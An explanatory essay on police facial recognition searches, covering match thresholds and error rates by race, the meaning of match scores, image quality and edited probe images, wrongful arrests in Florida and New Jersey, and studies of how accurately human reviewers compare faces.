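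The zeros at 0.9 should also be read with caution. By a common rule of thumb, if 3,914 independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three in 3,914, or one in 1,300. The laboratory used several pictures of each volunteer, so these trials were not independent and the true rate could be even higher.

The size of the national gallery matters even more, because it is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. If errors were independent and the larger gallery had the same mix of people, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the national database, and 2.7% would become about 94%. These are surely overestimates for 0.8, because the test's false positives were concentrated in particular groups, and the test gallery had a much larger share of Black and Asian people than the country's arrest figures do. Even so, 2.7% is not a sound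 estimate of how often real searches return strangers.

The laboratory also calculated how often each group would be wrongly ranked first if police searched for people in proportion to arrest numbers. Asian men accounted for about 7% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would make up 27% of the false candidates ranked first. The balanced test gallery probably exaggerates this result as well. Even so, the result suggests that Asian men like Alvi Choudhury would make up a larger share of false matches than of arrests.

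### What an "85% match" means

An officer may still read a score of 0.85 as an 85% chance that the photographs show the same person. Even Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, used the term "probability score" when it criticised officers for treating a match as evidence.

The different scales that products use make it easier to see that a score is not a percentage. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use a threshold of 0.64 for live searches, while Essex, with another supplier's software, uses 55. The laboratory used thresholds between 3052 and 3981 to test the software that will replace the national database's algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

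No fixed table could convert scores into probabilities either, because the probability that a match is right depends on facts that are not in the photographs, such as how often the offender is in the gallery. If the offender is in the gallery in half of 1,000 searches, then with the error rates that the laboratory found at 0.8, the software will find about 495 offenders and return strangers in about 14 searches, so 97% of its matches will be right. If the offender is in the gallery in only one search in twenty, it will find about 50 offenders and return strangers in about 26 searches, so only two thirds of its matches will be right. These figures ignore any strangers who appear alongside the right person.

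The share of matches that are right also depends on the offenders' race. At the same threshold of 0.8, with one offender in twenty in the gallery, about 99% of matches would be right if all the offenders were white, but only 49% if they were all Black. An officer who has learned from experience that matches at this level are nearly always right may have learned it mostly from cases with white suspects.

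### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The police have not disclosed which row of the table applies to them. Wilding and Boffey write that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, both refused to name the current threshold. But the Home Office says that at the threshold the police use, the algorithm finds over 99% of the people who are in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm found 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. The police threshold is therefore probably around 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

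The government received the laboratory's draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to another written answer, the Home Office's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the findings that September, and that the council then ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision a month later. Biometric Update's summary of the inspectorate's account dates both the announcement and the reversal to November. *Police* also states that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on the council's behalf, and that the government issues no guidance on it.

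According to the council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, or about 10,500 fewer such searches a month out of 25,000.

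Whether the police were right to object depends on how many of the missing 10,500 were the right person, and the published accounts do not give that number. The higher threshold spared innocent people and saved investigators' time if most were strangers, but it let offenders go unidentified if most were true matches. The laboratory's test suggests that few true matches should have disappeared, since the algorithm still found 91.9% of people at 0.9. But the test used good photographs, and a dark CCTV still of the right man may get a much lower score than a selfie would, so a higher threshold could remove many true matches in practice. Biometric Update's summary says that both false positives and successful matches fell, but not by how much.

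The police could have found out by investigating a sample of the candidates that the higher threshold removed. Without that sample, the number of "investigative leads" is a poor measure of success, because a false match counts as a lead until someone disproves it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked Wilding and Boffey whether the technology is only useful if its users accept the bias.

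A higher threshold is not fairer in every respect. At 0.9, the test produced no false positives, but the algorithm found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. It would therefore miss Black offenders more often, and Black people are also among the victims of unsolved crimes. But investigators can still find a missed offender by other methods, while a false match implicates an innocent person.

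The two human checks on every match may make up for the lower threshold, but the laboratory's study cannot show whether they do because it left out human review.

### What newer software can and cannot settle

Better software may make the dispute less important. The national database still uses a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which Cognitec has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace it. In the laboratory's test, Idemia's algorithm found everyone who was in the gallery and returned no strangers for any group, across a wide range of thresholds. The Home Office says this test used a similar dataset and method, so the result shows that the new algorithm does better than the old one on similar pictures,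 but not that it makes no errors on CCTV.

NIST, the US measurement laboratory whose tests Virginia relies on, uses much larger galleries. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports the 2026 results for Idemia's latest submission, which came first in searches of frontal police portraits. With 12 million people in the gallery, it missed 1.11% of the people it should have found. Its false positive identification rate was 0.1%, meaning that one in a thousand searches for someone outside the gallery returned a match. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, this implies a false match rate of about one in 12 billion, so the example of one in a million is far too pessimistic for the best software working with good portraits.

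The same article gives a miss rate of 0.05% for portraits in a gallery of the same size. It doesn't state the software's setting, which could easily explain the difference, because software misses fewer people when it is allowed to return more strangers. In its reports, NIST distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold, from "investigation", in which the software returns the closest faces for a person to sort. A police force that works from ranked lists should not quote the false positive rate from a test with a strict threshold.

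Miss rates rise quickly when the pictures get worse. Idemia's algorithm missed 0.55% of people when the probe image came from a webcam, 4.74% when travellers' visa photographs were compared with pictures from a kiosk, and 7.50% when the probe showed the face in profile. None of these tests used CCTV stills, which may combine a bad angle with poor light, blur and a partly covered face, so the results don't show how these defects together affect the miss rate.

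NIST (2019) attributed most remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came top of the list, but with a score too weak to distinguish the match from a false one, so a human had to decide. Software has improved since then, so the share is probably smaller now. Reviewers still have to decide the hard cases, with only the same poor images to work from.

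Test results apply to one version of one product. The FBI therefore expects suppliers competing for its next contract to submit NIST results for the exact version they are offering, according to Biometric Update's *FBI moves toward 2027 competition for biometric matching algorithms*. The FBI has not specified in its notice how good those results must be. NIST restarted its one-to-many tests with new datasets and rules on 30 November 2026, as Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters* reports, so later rankings may not be comparable with Idemia's.

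### Forensic science's test of validity

Forensic scientists have argued for years about when a court should trust an expert who says that two marks have the same source. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised President Obama, proposed a test for this in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council examined methods such as fingerprint, bite mark and firearm comparison, but not facial comparison. Its test could apply to a facial review because the reviewer also judges whether two patterns match.

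The test requires both "foundational validity" and "validity as applied". A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and measure its error rate under conditions like those of real casework. It has validity as applied if the examiner is capable of using it and did so properly in the case at hand. For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST accepted only "black-box" studies as proof of foundational validity. In such a study, many examiners judge many pairs, and the researchers, who know which pairs match, count the mistakes without asking how the examiners reached their decisions.

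PCAST accepted some error. It found fingerprint comparison foundationally valid even though the false positive rate could be as high as one in 306 in one study and one in 18 in another, allowing for statistical uncertainty. It rejected bite mark comparison. Firearm comparison fell short mainly because only one study had a suitable design, and PCAST wanted more than one group of researchers to obtain the result.

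For police facial recognition, this would mean testing the software and the reviewers together. Researchers would take CCTV stills of known people, search a large gallery, and give the lists of candidates to working reviewers, with the right person missing from a realistic share of the lists. Neither the National Physical Laboratory's test nor Idemia's NIST results do this. Passing would show that the method is valid, but each reviewer would then need to show the same ability in regular tests, and years of service would not count as proof of it.

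In a January 2021 statement, the US Department of Justice rejected much of PCAST's approach, arguing that research other than black-box studies can also establish validity. This argument has some merit for firearms, where scientists can study how a barrel marks a bullet, but less for faces. A reviewer's judgment that two pictures show the same person depends on impressions that nobody can check against a physical process, so the obvious way to measure the accuracy of such judgments is to count right and wrong answers.

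A better objection is that an average error rate may not fit the case at hand. A reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time over a mixed set of pictures may be almost always right with passport photographs and little better than chance with a blurred face under a hood. PCAST's answer is to test under realistic conditions, but both kinds of picture are realistic, so a useful study would have to report results separately for different levels of image quality.

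PCAST also suggested in an appendix that a false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower depending on the use. A 5% rate might be acceptable for an examiner who compares one suspect's fingerprint with one mark. But a reviewer who checks ten false candidates, with an independent 5% chance of accepting each, has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one. So the acceptable rate depends on the length of the candidate list.

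### Weighing a match with a likelihood ratio

Many forensic scientists prefer to avoid a yes-or-no verdict. They report how strongly a finding supports one explanation over another:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if the images show the same person ÷ probability of the finding if they show different people

A ratio of 1 means that the finding is no help. A ratio of 1,000 means that it is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person. To turn this into a probability of identity, one needs to know how likely a match was before the comparison, expressed as odds:

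Odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If the offender could equally be any of 10 million people, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives a particular candidate about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the offender. If independent evidence has already narrowed the field to 100 equally likely people, the same ratio makes that chance about 91%. The reviewer can therefore say how strongly the images support a match, while the investigator uses the other evidence in the file to estimate the odds before the comparison.

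The formula also allows a fairer reading of the laboratory's results. At 0.8, a search was 99.0% likely to return the right person if that person was in the gallery, and 2.7% likely to return a stranger if not, a ratio of about 37. The ratio was about 18 for Black people and roughly 2,500 for white people, though the figure for white people is based on so few errors that it could easily be several times too high or too low. If one offender in twenty is in the gallery, the odds before a search are one to 19. Multiplying by 37 gives odds of about two to one, or a probability of about two thirds, as in the earlier example.

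A ratio is only useful if it is calibrated. A ratio of 1,000 should occur 1,000 times as often among pairs of images of the same person as among pairs of different people. To check this, researchers need a large set of image pairs with known answers, taken under conditions similar to those of the case. Such a set also lets them calculate a ratio for human verdicts. A "yes" from the invented reviewer who accepted 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones would have a ratio of 4.5, which is modest support for a match.

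Multiplying the software's 37 by the reviewer's 4.5 gives about 167, but that result is correct only if the reviewer is fooled by no more than 20% of the strangers the software selects. A rate measured on ordinary pairs of strangers will be too low for these candidates, because the software picks people who look like the offender and the same likeness may fool a person. Researchers therefore have to measure the reviewer's rate on candidates that a search has returned.

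English judges have been wary of likelihood ratios. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case involving a shoe print, the Court of Appeal criticised an expert for calculating one from figures on how common the shoes were, because the data behind those figures were not good enough. Many forensic scientists thought the court had misunderstood the method, which only makes explicit a judgement that experts otherwise make in their heads. But the court's concern about data was reasonable, because a number can be as much of a guess as a phrase such as "moderate support", even though it looks more exact.

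Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST, made a related criticism in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). An expert has to choose a model and a set of comparison data, and other reasonable choices may give very different ratios. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to show the range of results as well as a single figure. Police officers may also misread the ratio, as they misread scores. They can easily take "a thousand times more probable if it is the same man" to mean "a thousand to one that it is the same man", which ignores the millions of other people in the gallery.

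Someone still has to decide whether a likelihood ratio of 37 is enough to justify a visit, or 1,000 enough to show a suspect to a witness. PCAST's approach and the likelihood ratio are therefore best used together, with error studies to show that the reviewers are competent and calibrated ratios to show how strong the evidence from a particular match is.

Error rates and likelihood ratios both depend on test images that resemble the one in the case. The laboratory's figure of 37 came from photographs in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, so a reviewer cannot apply it to a dark, blurred still. Someone has to judge the quality of the probe image before deciding which error rate or likelihood ratio applies.

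## Checking the probe image and the search settings

Some probe images are so poor that no published error rate applies to them. In November 2023, an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, watched security footage of a man who had allegedly tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's. According to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the officer photographed the screen with a phone instead of taking a copy. The pictures were low-resolution and showed the face at an angle and partly in shadow. A search with them returned Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, with what the police report called 93% confidence. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work.

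The mistakes in Dillon's case began before anyone used the "unreliable facial recognition software" that the American Civil Liberties Union blames in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on Dillon's behalf. The restaurant had the original recording, and its manager recognised the man as a regular customer, so there may have been better footage of him from other days. Vigilant Solutions' *Facial Recognition*, a supplier's guide, encourages police to search with poor pictures, but even it tells them to avoid photographing a screen. British inspectors have also found that officers submit poor images.

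### How poor images affect the software and the reviewer

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) blurred or shrank good photographs of known people, then searched for each person in a gallery of sharp photographs. The right person was always in the gallery. Strangers' scores hardly changed as the probe image got worse, but the right person's score fell until strangers began to outrank them. At the strongest blur, a stranger ranked first in more than 1% of searches for women. When the face measured only 28 by 28 pixels, this happened in more than 10%.

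Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, seem to have found the opposite. They searched for computer-generated faces in a gallery of 167 and got the most false positives when the image was close to its original quality. As the image got worse, the software mostly missed people instead.

The two results are compatible because the searches had different settings. Bhatta and colleagues counted the top-ranked candidate, however low the score. Cuellar and colleagues counted only candidates who scored above a fixed threshold, and a badly blurred face rarely scores that high against anyone. One system could therefore return no candidates for a CCTV image while another returns a full list of wrong ones for the same image.

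Cuellar and colleagues' test produced the most false positives when the image looked ideal, which is when they warn that investigators are least likely to question a result. However, the test used synthetic faces and a tiny gallery. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) found that accuracy on synthetic faces could differ substantially from accuracy on real faces unless researchers corrected for the difference.

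An image can also look fine to a person and be difficult for software. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, digitally added dark glasses to about 15,000 good photographs. The glasses reduced accuracy about as much as strong blur did, or as shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels. Glasses and blur together reduced it much more than either alone. Software can also match faces on features unrelated to identity. In an example from Vigilant Solutions, a probe image with closed eyes returned mostly candidates whose eyes were fully or partly closed, a likeness that a reviewer would know to ignore.

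A reviewer may need more detail than the software does. The algorithms that Bhatta and colleagues tested reduce every face to 112 by 112 pixels before analysing it, so a sharper picture gives them no extra detail. But it may show a reviewer a mole, a scar or the shape of an ear lobe, which can distinguish two people who look alike. A blurred picture loses these details but keeps the hair, complexion and general shape of the face, which a lookalike is likely to share. An image can therefore be good enough to search with but too poor for a person to confirm the result.

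### Pixels between the eyes

The simplest published standard is the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. For gallery photographs, *Face Watchlist Best Practices*, a supplier's guide, requires at least 90 pixels and recommends 120. It does not set these figures for probe images. In a set of 3.5 million image pairs that Gentric (2021) presented for Idemia, only 2.1% of the identity document photographs had fewer than 90 pixels between the eyes.

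A minimum of 90 pixels between the eyes would be a poor way to predict which probe images lead to errors. The 28-pixel-wide faces in the blur and resolution study had about nine pixels between the eyes, assuming that distance is about a third of the face's width. The software still ranked the right person first in most of those searches, although the gallery held thousands of people rather than millions. A 90-pixel rule would therefore reject many images that software can use. It would also accept a sharp photograph of someone in sunglasses, because the glasses do not change the distance between the eyes.

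According to the University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think*, the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 also includes measures of sharpness, lighting, head angle, facial expression, image compression and whether the eyes are open. The free software OFIQ can calculate these measures. But "quality" here means how useful the image is to an algorithm, so a good result does not show that a person can compare the face.

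Bhatta and colleagues suggest that each system's operators test it on degraded photographs of known people and set their own limits for blur and resolution. Such tests are a better basis for a cut-off than a pixel count taken from elsewhere. Police could also test their reviewers on the same images, and the reviewers will probably need a stricter limit than the system does.

### Edited and substituted faces

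When an image is too poor to search with, police sometimes change it. In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy filmed a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a search returned no useful candidates. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives found good photographs of Harrelson online and searched with those. They chose a man from the results who they thought matched the suspect, and officers eventually arrested him for petty theft.

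He may have been the thief, but the search provided almost no evidence of it. The software had measured how much each candidate looked like Harrelson, so the thief could appear on the list only if he was in the gallery and the software found him similar to Harrelson. The detectives could check the candidates only against the original still, which had already failed to produce a useful lead. The identification therefore depended entirely on people comparing faces using a picture that was too poor for the software.

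Garvie, who advises defence lawyers on police facial recognition, describes less drastic edits in a 2021 affidavit. Police have pasted another person's eyes or mouth onto a suspect's face, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and blended photographs of two people. The algorithm gives the added features the same weight as the real ones.

In its guide, Vigilant Solutions recommends pasting in open eyes when the suspect's are closed, and says that neither their colour nor their exact position matters. It reports that the technique has returned candidates "hundreds – if not thousands – of times", but a returned candidate is not necessarily the right person. The company is right that software uses the eyes to align the face and may mistake nostrils for eyes when the head is tilted back. An operator can solve this by marking where the eyes are, without adding anyone else's features. Flipping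 a mirrored selfie back is also harmless because it adds no one else's features.

Adding sunglasses to the gallery photographs when the suspect is wearing them is an even better example of an honest edit. It hides the same part of everyone's face, so nobody has to guess what the suspect's eyes look like. Tian and colleagues recovered about 38% of the accuracy lost to sunglasses this way.

Generative AI has made such guesses easy to produce and hard to notice. A tool that enlarges a face from 28 by 28 pixels to 224 by 224 has to supply 63 of every 64 pixels, which it fills with plausible facial details. Many different people would look the same at the lower resolution, and the tool shows only one possible face. If clear images do produce more false positives at a fixed threshold, as Cuellar and colleagues found, sharpening might also raise a stranger's score above the threshold without adding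 any information about the offender, though they did not test AI sharpening.

Current standards allow image editing but restrict how edited images are used. ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, accepts in its *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024) that manual processing may help with low-resolution or heavily compressed images. In announcing the standard, ASTM International (2024) said that changes should be minimal and that users should compare the results with the original. A NIST (2026) reference document on generative AI notes that such tools create "visually appealing" images, but that existing standards require examiners to base their final opinion on the original.

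That requirement protects the final comparison, but the search may already have used an invented face to select the candidates the reviewer sees. The reviewer can then rule out a lookalike only if the original is clear enough, and police rarely need to sharpen an image that clear.

### A correct match to an innocent man

In another Jacksonville case, the photographs were good enough and the search correctly identified the man in them. Someone using the dating app Skout had sent two photographs to an undercover officer, believing the officer was a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with them and arrested a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager, whom Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls Nick. But the Skout account belonged to a known sex offender, who had copied the photographs from Nick's Facebook page, according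 to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. After Nick posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children.

This search was a success by the usual measures, because Nick was in the gallery and the software found him. A first and a second reviewer would both have been right to say that the images showed the same person. The mistake was to assume that the man in the photographs had sent them.

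CCTV footage from the scene shows somebody who was there, but a photograph sent by a suspect may show anyone. A web search for the two pictures might have led to Nick's Facebook page, and Skout's account records might have led to the sender. Webster-Bass (2026) reports in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* that the lead officer relied on AI instead of fully investigating the crime.

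Identity documents raise the same problem. In the case of Nijeer Parks, wrongly arrested by New Jersey police in 2019, the probe image came from a driving licence left at the scene (King, 2023). A licence photograph may show the person who dropped the licence, the victim of a theft or, if the licence is forged, someone unconnected with the case. Before comparing any faces, the reviewer should ask what evidence connects the face in the image with the offence.

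### The gallery, the threshold and the date

Next, the reviewer needs to know how the search produced its list. King searched a research gallery for his own face, which was not in it, and still got ten candidates. The highest score in either of his two examples was 0.37, on a scale where scores above 0.7 indicate a likely match. With a threshold of 0.7, the list would have been empty. A reviewer who didn't know that the search had no threshold might have assumed that one of the ten was probably King.

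The right person may rank far down the results for a low-resolution image, so Vigilant Solutions advises using lists of 200 to 500 candidates. But the reviewer must then reject hundreds of strangers using the worst pictures. If the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong face, they are almost certain to accept at least one in 200.

The choice of gallery matters too. Florida's system, which found Nick, holds about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs, roughly twice as many images as the British national database. Reason reports that before the search that led to Dillon, the investigator had checked the pictures against jail booking photographs and the sex offender registry and found no match. Garvie points out that if a search fails to return the suspect's photograph from a gallery that contains it, that failure casts doubt on a later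 match from another gallery. The same applies if the police search with several frames of a video and only one returns the suspect.

Operators may limit a search by sex, race or location, which shortens the candidate list but excludes the offender if they guess wrong. If they search only for people who live near the crime, the investigator cannot treat a candidate's nearby address as corroboration.

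*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta and Dhakal, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whether the offender is in the gallery. If the top candidate is the right person, that person's other photographs should also rank high, but if the candidate is a stranger who looks similar in one picture, the stranger's other photographs should rank lower. The method also worked on blurred images and on faces with sunglasses, but it needs several gallery photographs of the candidate.

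The date of the gallery photograph is easier to check. According to a 2019 affidavit published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, many algorithms become less accurate when the two photographs are six or more years apart. Garvie adds that software may then miss the right person and return strangers who were closer in age to the offender when they were photographed. A six-year limit would not have helped Alvi Choudhury, whose custody photograph was less than five years old. The reviewer should therefore compare the candidate's age in the photograph with their age on the day of the offence, rather than rely on a fixed limit, and ask for a more recent picture if the difference matters.

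### When to reject an image

A reviewer could reasonably refuse to compare the faces if:

- nobody can say where the image came from or why the person in it is thought to be the offender;
- the original is missing, or the probe image includes facial features that the camera did not record;
- blur, shadow, angle or covering hides so much that no visible feature could rule out a lookalike;
- the image is worse than any on which the force has tested both its software and its reviewers;
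- the operator cannot say which gallery, threshold and filters produced the list.

The rule about visible features is the hardest to apply consistently. As a safeguard, the reviewer can list the usable features before seeing any candidate. If the list contains only "young, dark curly hair", the reviewer should stop there. For most of the other problems, the reviewer can send the request back, because the investigator may be able to get the original recording or find out who took the picture.

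The record should include the original file, its source, the frame chosen and every edited version. It should also give the software version, gallery, threshold, filters, length of the candidate list, date of the candidate's photograph and any earlier searches that found nobody. Vigilant Solutions recommends documenting every edit, and Garvie argues that the defence should receive this information. The reviewer can check the threshold without seeing the candidate's own score.

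Reviewers should also record the images they reject and why. Otherwise an investigator can crop or sharpen the same still and send it to another reviewer, who will not know that a colleague has already rejected it.

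## Comparing the two faces and how often reviewers are right

If the probe image is good enough, the reviewer has to decide whether the two faces belong to the same person. This is harder than it feels. People routinely recognise friends across the street, in old photographs or under hats, but that skill depends on knowing the person, and a reviewer has usually never met the offender or the candidate.

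### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Someone who has seen a face hundreds of times knows how it changes with age, light, expression and angle, so they can recognize it even in a bad new picture. A reviewer may have only one photograph of each person. If the noses look different, the reviewer cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from the noses themselves or from the cameras.

In *Identity in the spotlight*, Searston and Carragher (2026) showed people four small circles of a face, one from each quarter. Three circles came from one photograph and the fourth from another, and the viewers judged whether the fourth showed the same person. They did better with familiar faces, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the circles' positions. Knowing a face seems to mean knowing how its parts fit together, which a stranger cannot learn from one picture.

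*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) reports that the average person comparing strangers' faces is right 60% to 90% of the time on many laboratory tests. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017) gives an error rate of up to 20% even for sharp, evenly lit photographs taken from the front. Accuracy falls further when the photographs were taken months apart or are of poor quality, and police often face both problems.

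An officer who has dealt with a candidate for years is in a much better position to compare the two faces than a reviewer who has not. But that officer also knows things about the candidate that should not affect the comparison.

### Comparing feature by feature

Specialists use a method to compensate for being unfamiliar with the faces they compare. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidelines for the field, wants examiners to compare individual features instead of trusting their overall impression. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from the American organisation that coordinates forensic standards, describes the procedure in four steps. The examiner analyses each image to see whether it shows enough detail, compares the features, and evaluates how much weight the similarities and differences deserve. A second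 examiner may then verify the opinion. Practitioners call this procedure ACE-V, after the steps' initials.

ASTM (2018) publishes a checklist of features for comparing faces, based on FISWG's. It divides the face into components, such as the nose, then lists each component's characteristics, such as the nostrils, and their descriptors, such as nostril shape. Examiners also look for scars, marks and tattoos, which can distinguish two people with otherwise very similar features.

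OSAC advises against labels such as "round face" or "Roman nose", because observers apply them differently. Examiners may lay one image over another only as an aid, and only if both show the face from the same viewpoint. They may not measure distances and angles on the photographs to support an identification, since research has found the results inconsistent. A different lens or camera position can change the apparent proportions of a face.

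The differences Alvi Choudhury saw between himself and the burglar show why the evaluation step matters. The burglar's missing beard and lighter skin would not rule Choudhury out, because a man can shave and lighting can change how his skin looks. The burglar's bigger nose could have ruled him out if both pictures were clear and taken from similar angles. Their shared curly hair would be weak evidence of a match because so many people have it.

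OSAC does not specify how many features must agree before an examiner accepts a match, or how clear a difference must be to reject one. It justifies the method mainly by the collective experience of practitioners. It also cites Bacci, Davimes and colleagues (2021) as evidence that the method is highly accurate when examiners compare a controlled photograph with an uncontrolled one, but those researchers found that poor resolution, angle and lighting affected accuracy. The guide also excludes facial recognition algorithms, so it gives no advice on how to treat a likeness that software found by searching millions of faces.

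### Facial reviewers and facial examiners

The guide distinguishes three levels of facial comparison. An assessment is a quick check, such as the one at a passport desk, and often leaves no record. A review is a more careful comparison that may give investigators a lead. An examination is the most rigorous and is usually done to produce evidence for a court.

OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2022) defines a facial reviewer as someone who generally works through a candidate list from a search. The person who checks the results of a retrospective search for the police is therefore a reviewer, not an examiner. OSAC recommends that a second person verify examinations but makes this optional for reviews, which makes sense if a review only produces a lead, but much less sense if officers arrest people based on that lead.

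NIST slides from 2019 proposed the same minimum training levels for reviewers and examiners in everything except presenting evidence in court, and both would have to take an aptitude test. In practice, "trained" can mean almost anything. According to its *Discipline Overview*, the International Association for Identification, a professional body for forensic specialists, offers no certification in facial identification.

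### What passport officers get wrong

Passport officers compare strangers' faces for a living. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 of them at the Sydney passport office. The officers averaged more than eight years of experience, and all but three had taken a short course on comparing faces part by part.

In one test, students walked up to the desks of 30 officers, who had ten seconds to compare each student with a photograph on a screen. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of those that showed somebody else. The test was easier than their real job because the photographs were only days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor's picture from just 17 students of the same sex, which limited how similar the two faces could be.

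In another test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs. Across both groups, they correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89% of the pairs that showed two different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall. On a standard test of face matching, 30 officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

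Experience made no difference in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely find out whether they were right, and may not realise how hard the task is because they find it easy to recognise people they know. Police reviewers may have the same problem, since a wrong match can look like any other lead that didn't work out.

The result may not hold for every workforce. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, 2024) cites German passport officers who outperformed novices, but experience does not guarantee accuracy.

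### When software chooses the faces

A police reviewer has a harder task than the officers in Sydney, because software has chosen the candidates for their resemblance to the person being sought. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reproduced this task with real passport applications. A program by Cognitec, which also supplied the algorithm for Britain's Police National Database, searched over a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant into half of the lists. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that the applicant was not in the list.

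| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%. That person would be useless for catching fraud, but the comparison shows how little the officers' judgement added to the software's results. The officers reviewed an average of 60 lists a day in their normal jobs.

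Ageing caused some of the errors, since adults' old photographs were nearly ten years out of date in a similar test, and a third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly. But ageing cannot explain why people did about as badly when the applicant was not in the list, often picking one of the eight strangers in it. White and colleagues blame the size of the gallery, because a program searching a million faces will find closer lookalikes than a researcher picking from a few dozen. The British database is about 19 times larger.

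The results by applicants' race offer some support for this explanation. Participants did slightly better with non-white applicants (52.3% correct) than with white ones (48.1%), although earlier studies had found that people make more errors with faces of another race. About three quarters of Australian passport holders were white, so the software could search many more faces for a lookalike of a white applicant.

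People who compare faces have biases too, so nobody can assume that human review cancels out the software's bias. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) gave 545 non-experts face-matching questions in which the wrong answers showed people of the same sex and skin type. Participants were less accurate with women and with darker-skinned people, and more accurate with people who resembled themselves. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the British algorithm also made more false matches for Black and Asian people. If reviewers find the same faces hard, they will do least to correct the software where it makes the most mistakes.

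### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

Some people are much better than others at comparing faces. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared students with three groups of specialists: examiners who write reports for courts, reviewers who make quicker decisions on matters such as visas, and super-recognisers, who are naturally good at recognising faces. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (Route Fifty, 2018), written by members of the research team, reports that students had error rates above 30% and professionals below 10%. Nine of the 87 professionals got the maximum score. According to Neuroscience News' *Man Versus Machine*, all four algorithms in the study scored within the human range, and the newest beat the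 median examiner.

Examiners' error rate of under 10% on pairs of photographs is consistent with the 31% rate on candidate lists, because a list offers eight chances to pick the wrong person and 18 seconds is too short for a careful comparison. Other studies have found that examiners' advantage is larger when they have more time and better images. A police force therefore loses much of the benefit of training if it gives examiners a blurred still and only a few seconds.

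Untrained super-recognisers do about as well as trained examiners. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave seven super-recognisers the Australian candidate lists. They got 76% right, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The groups were so small that the difference between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be chance.

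Forensic examiners and super-recognisers express their opinions differently. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (2022), Hahn, Tang and colleagues asked both groups to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers mostly chose ratings near the two ends, where confidence is highest. Investigators need to know which matches are doubtful, so a reviewer who is nearly always certain may be less useful than an equally accurate one who sometimes expresses doubt.

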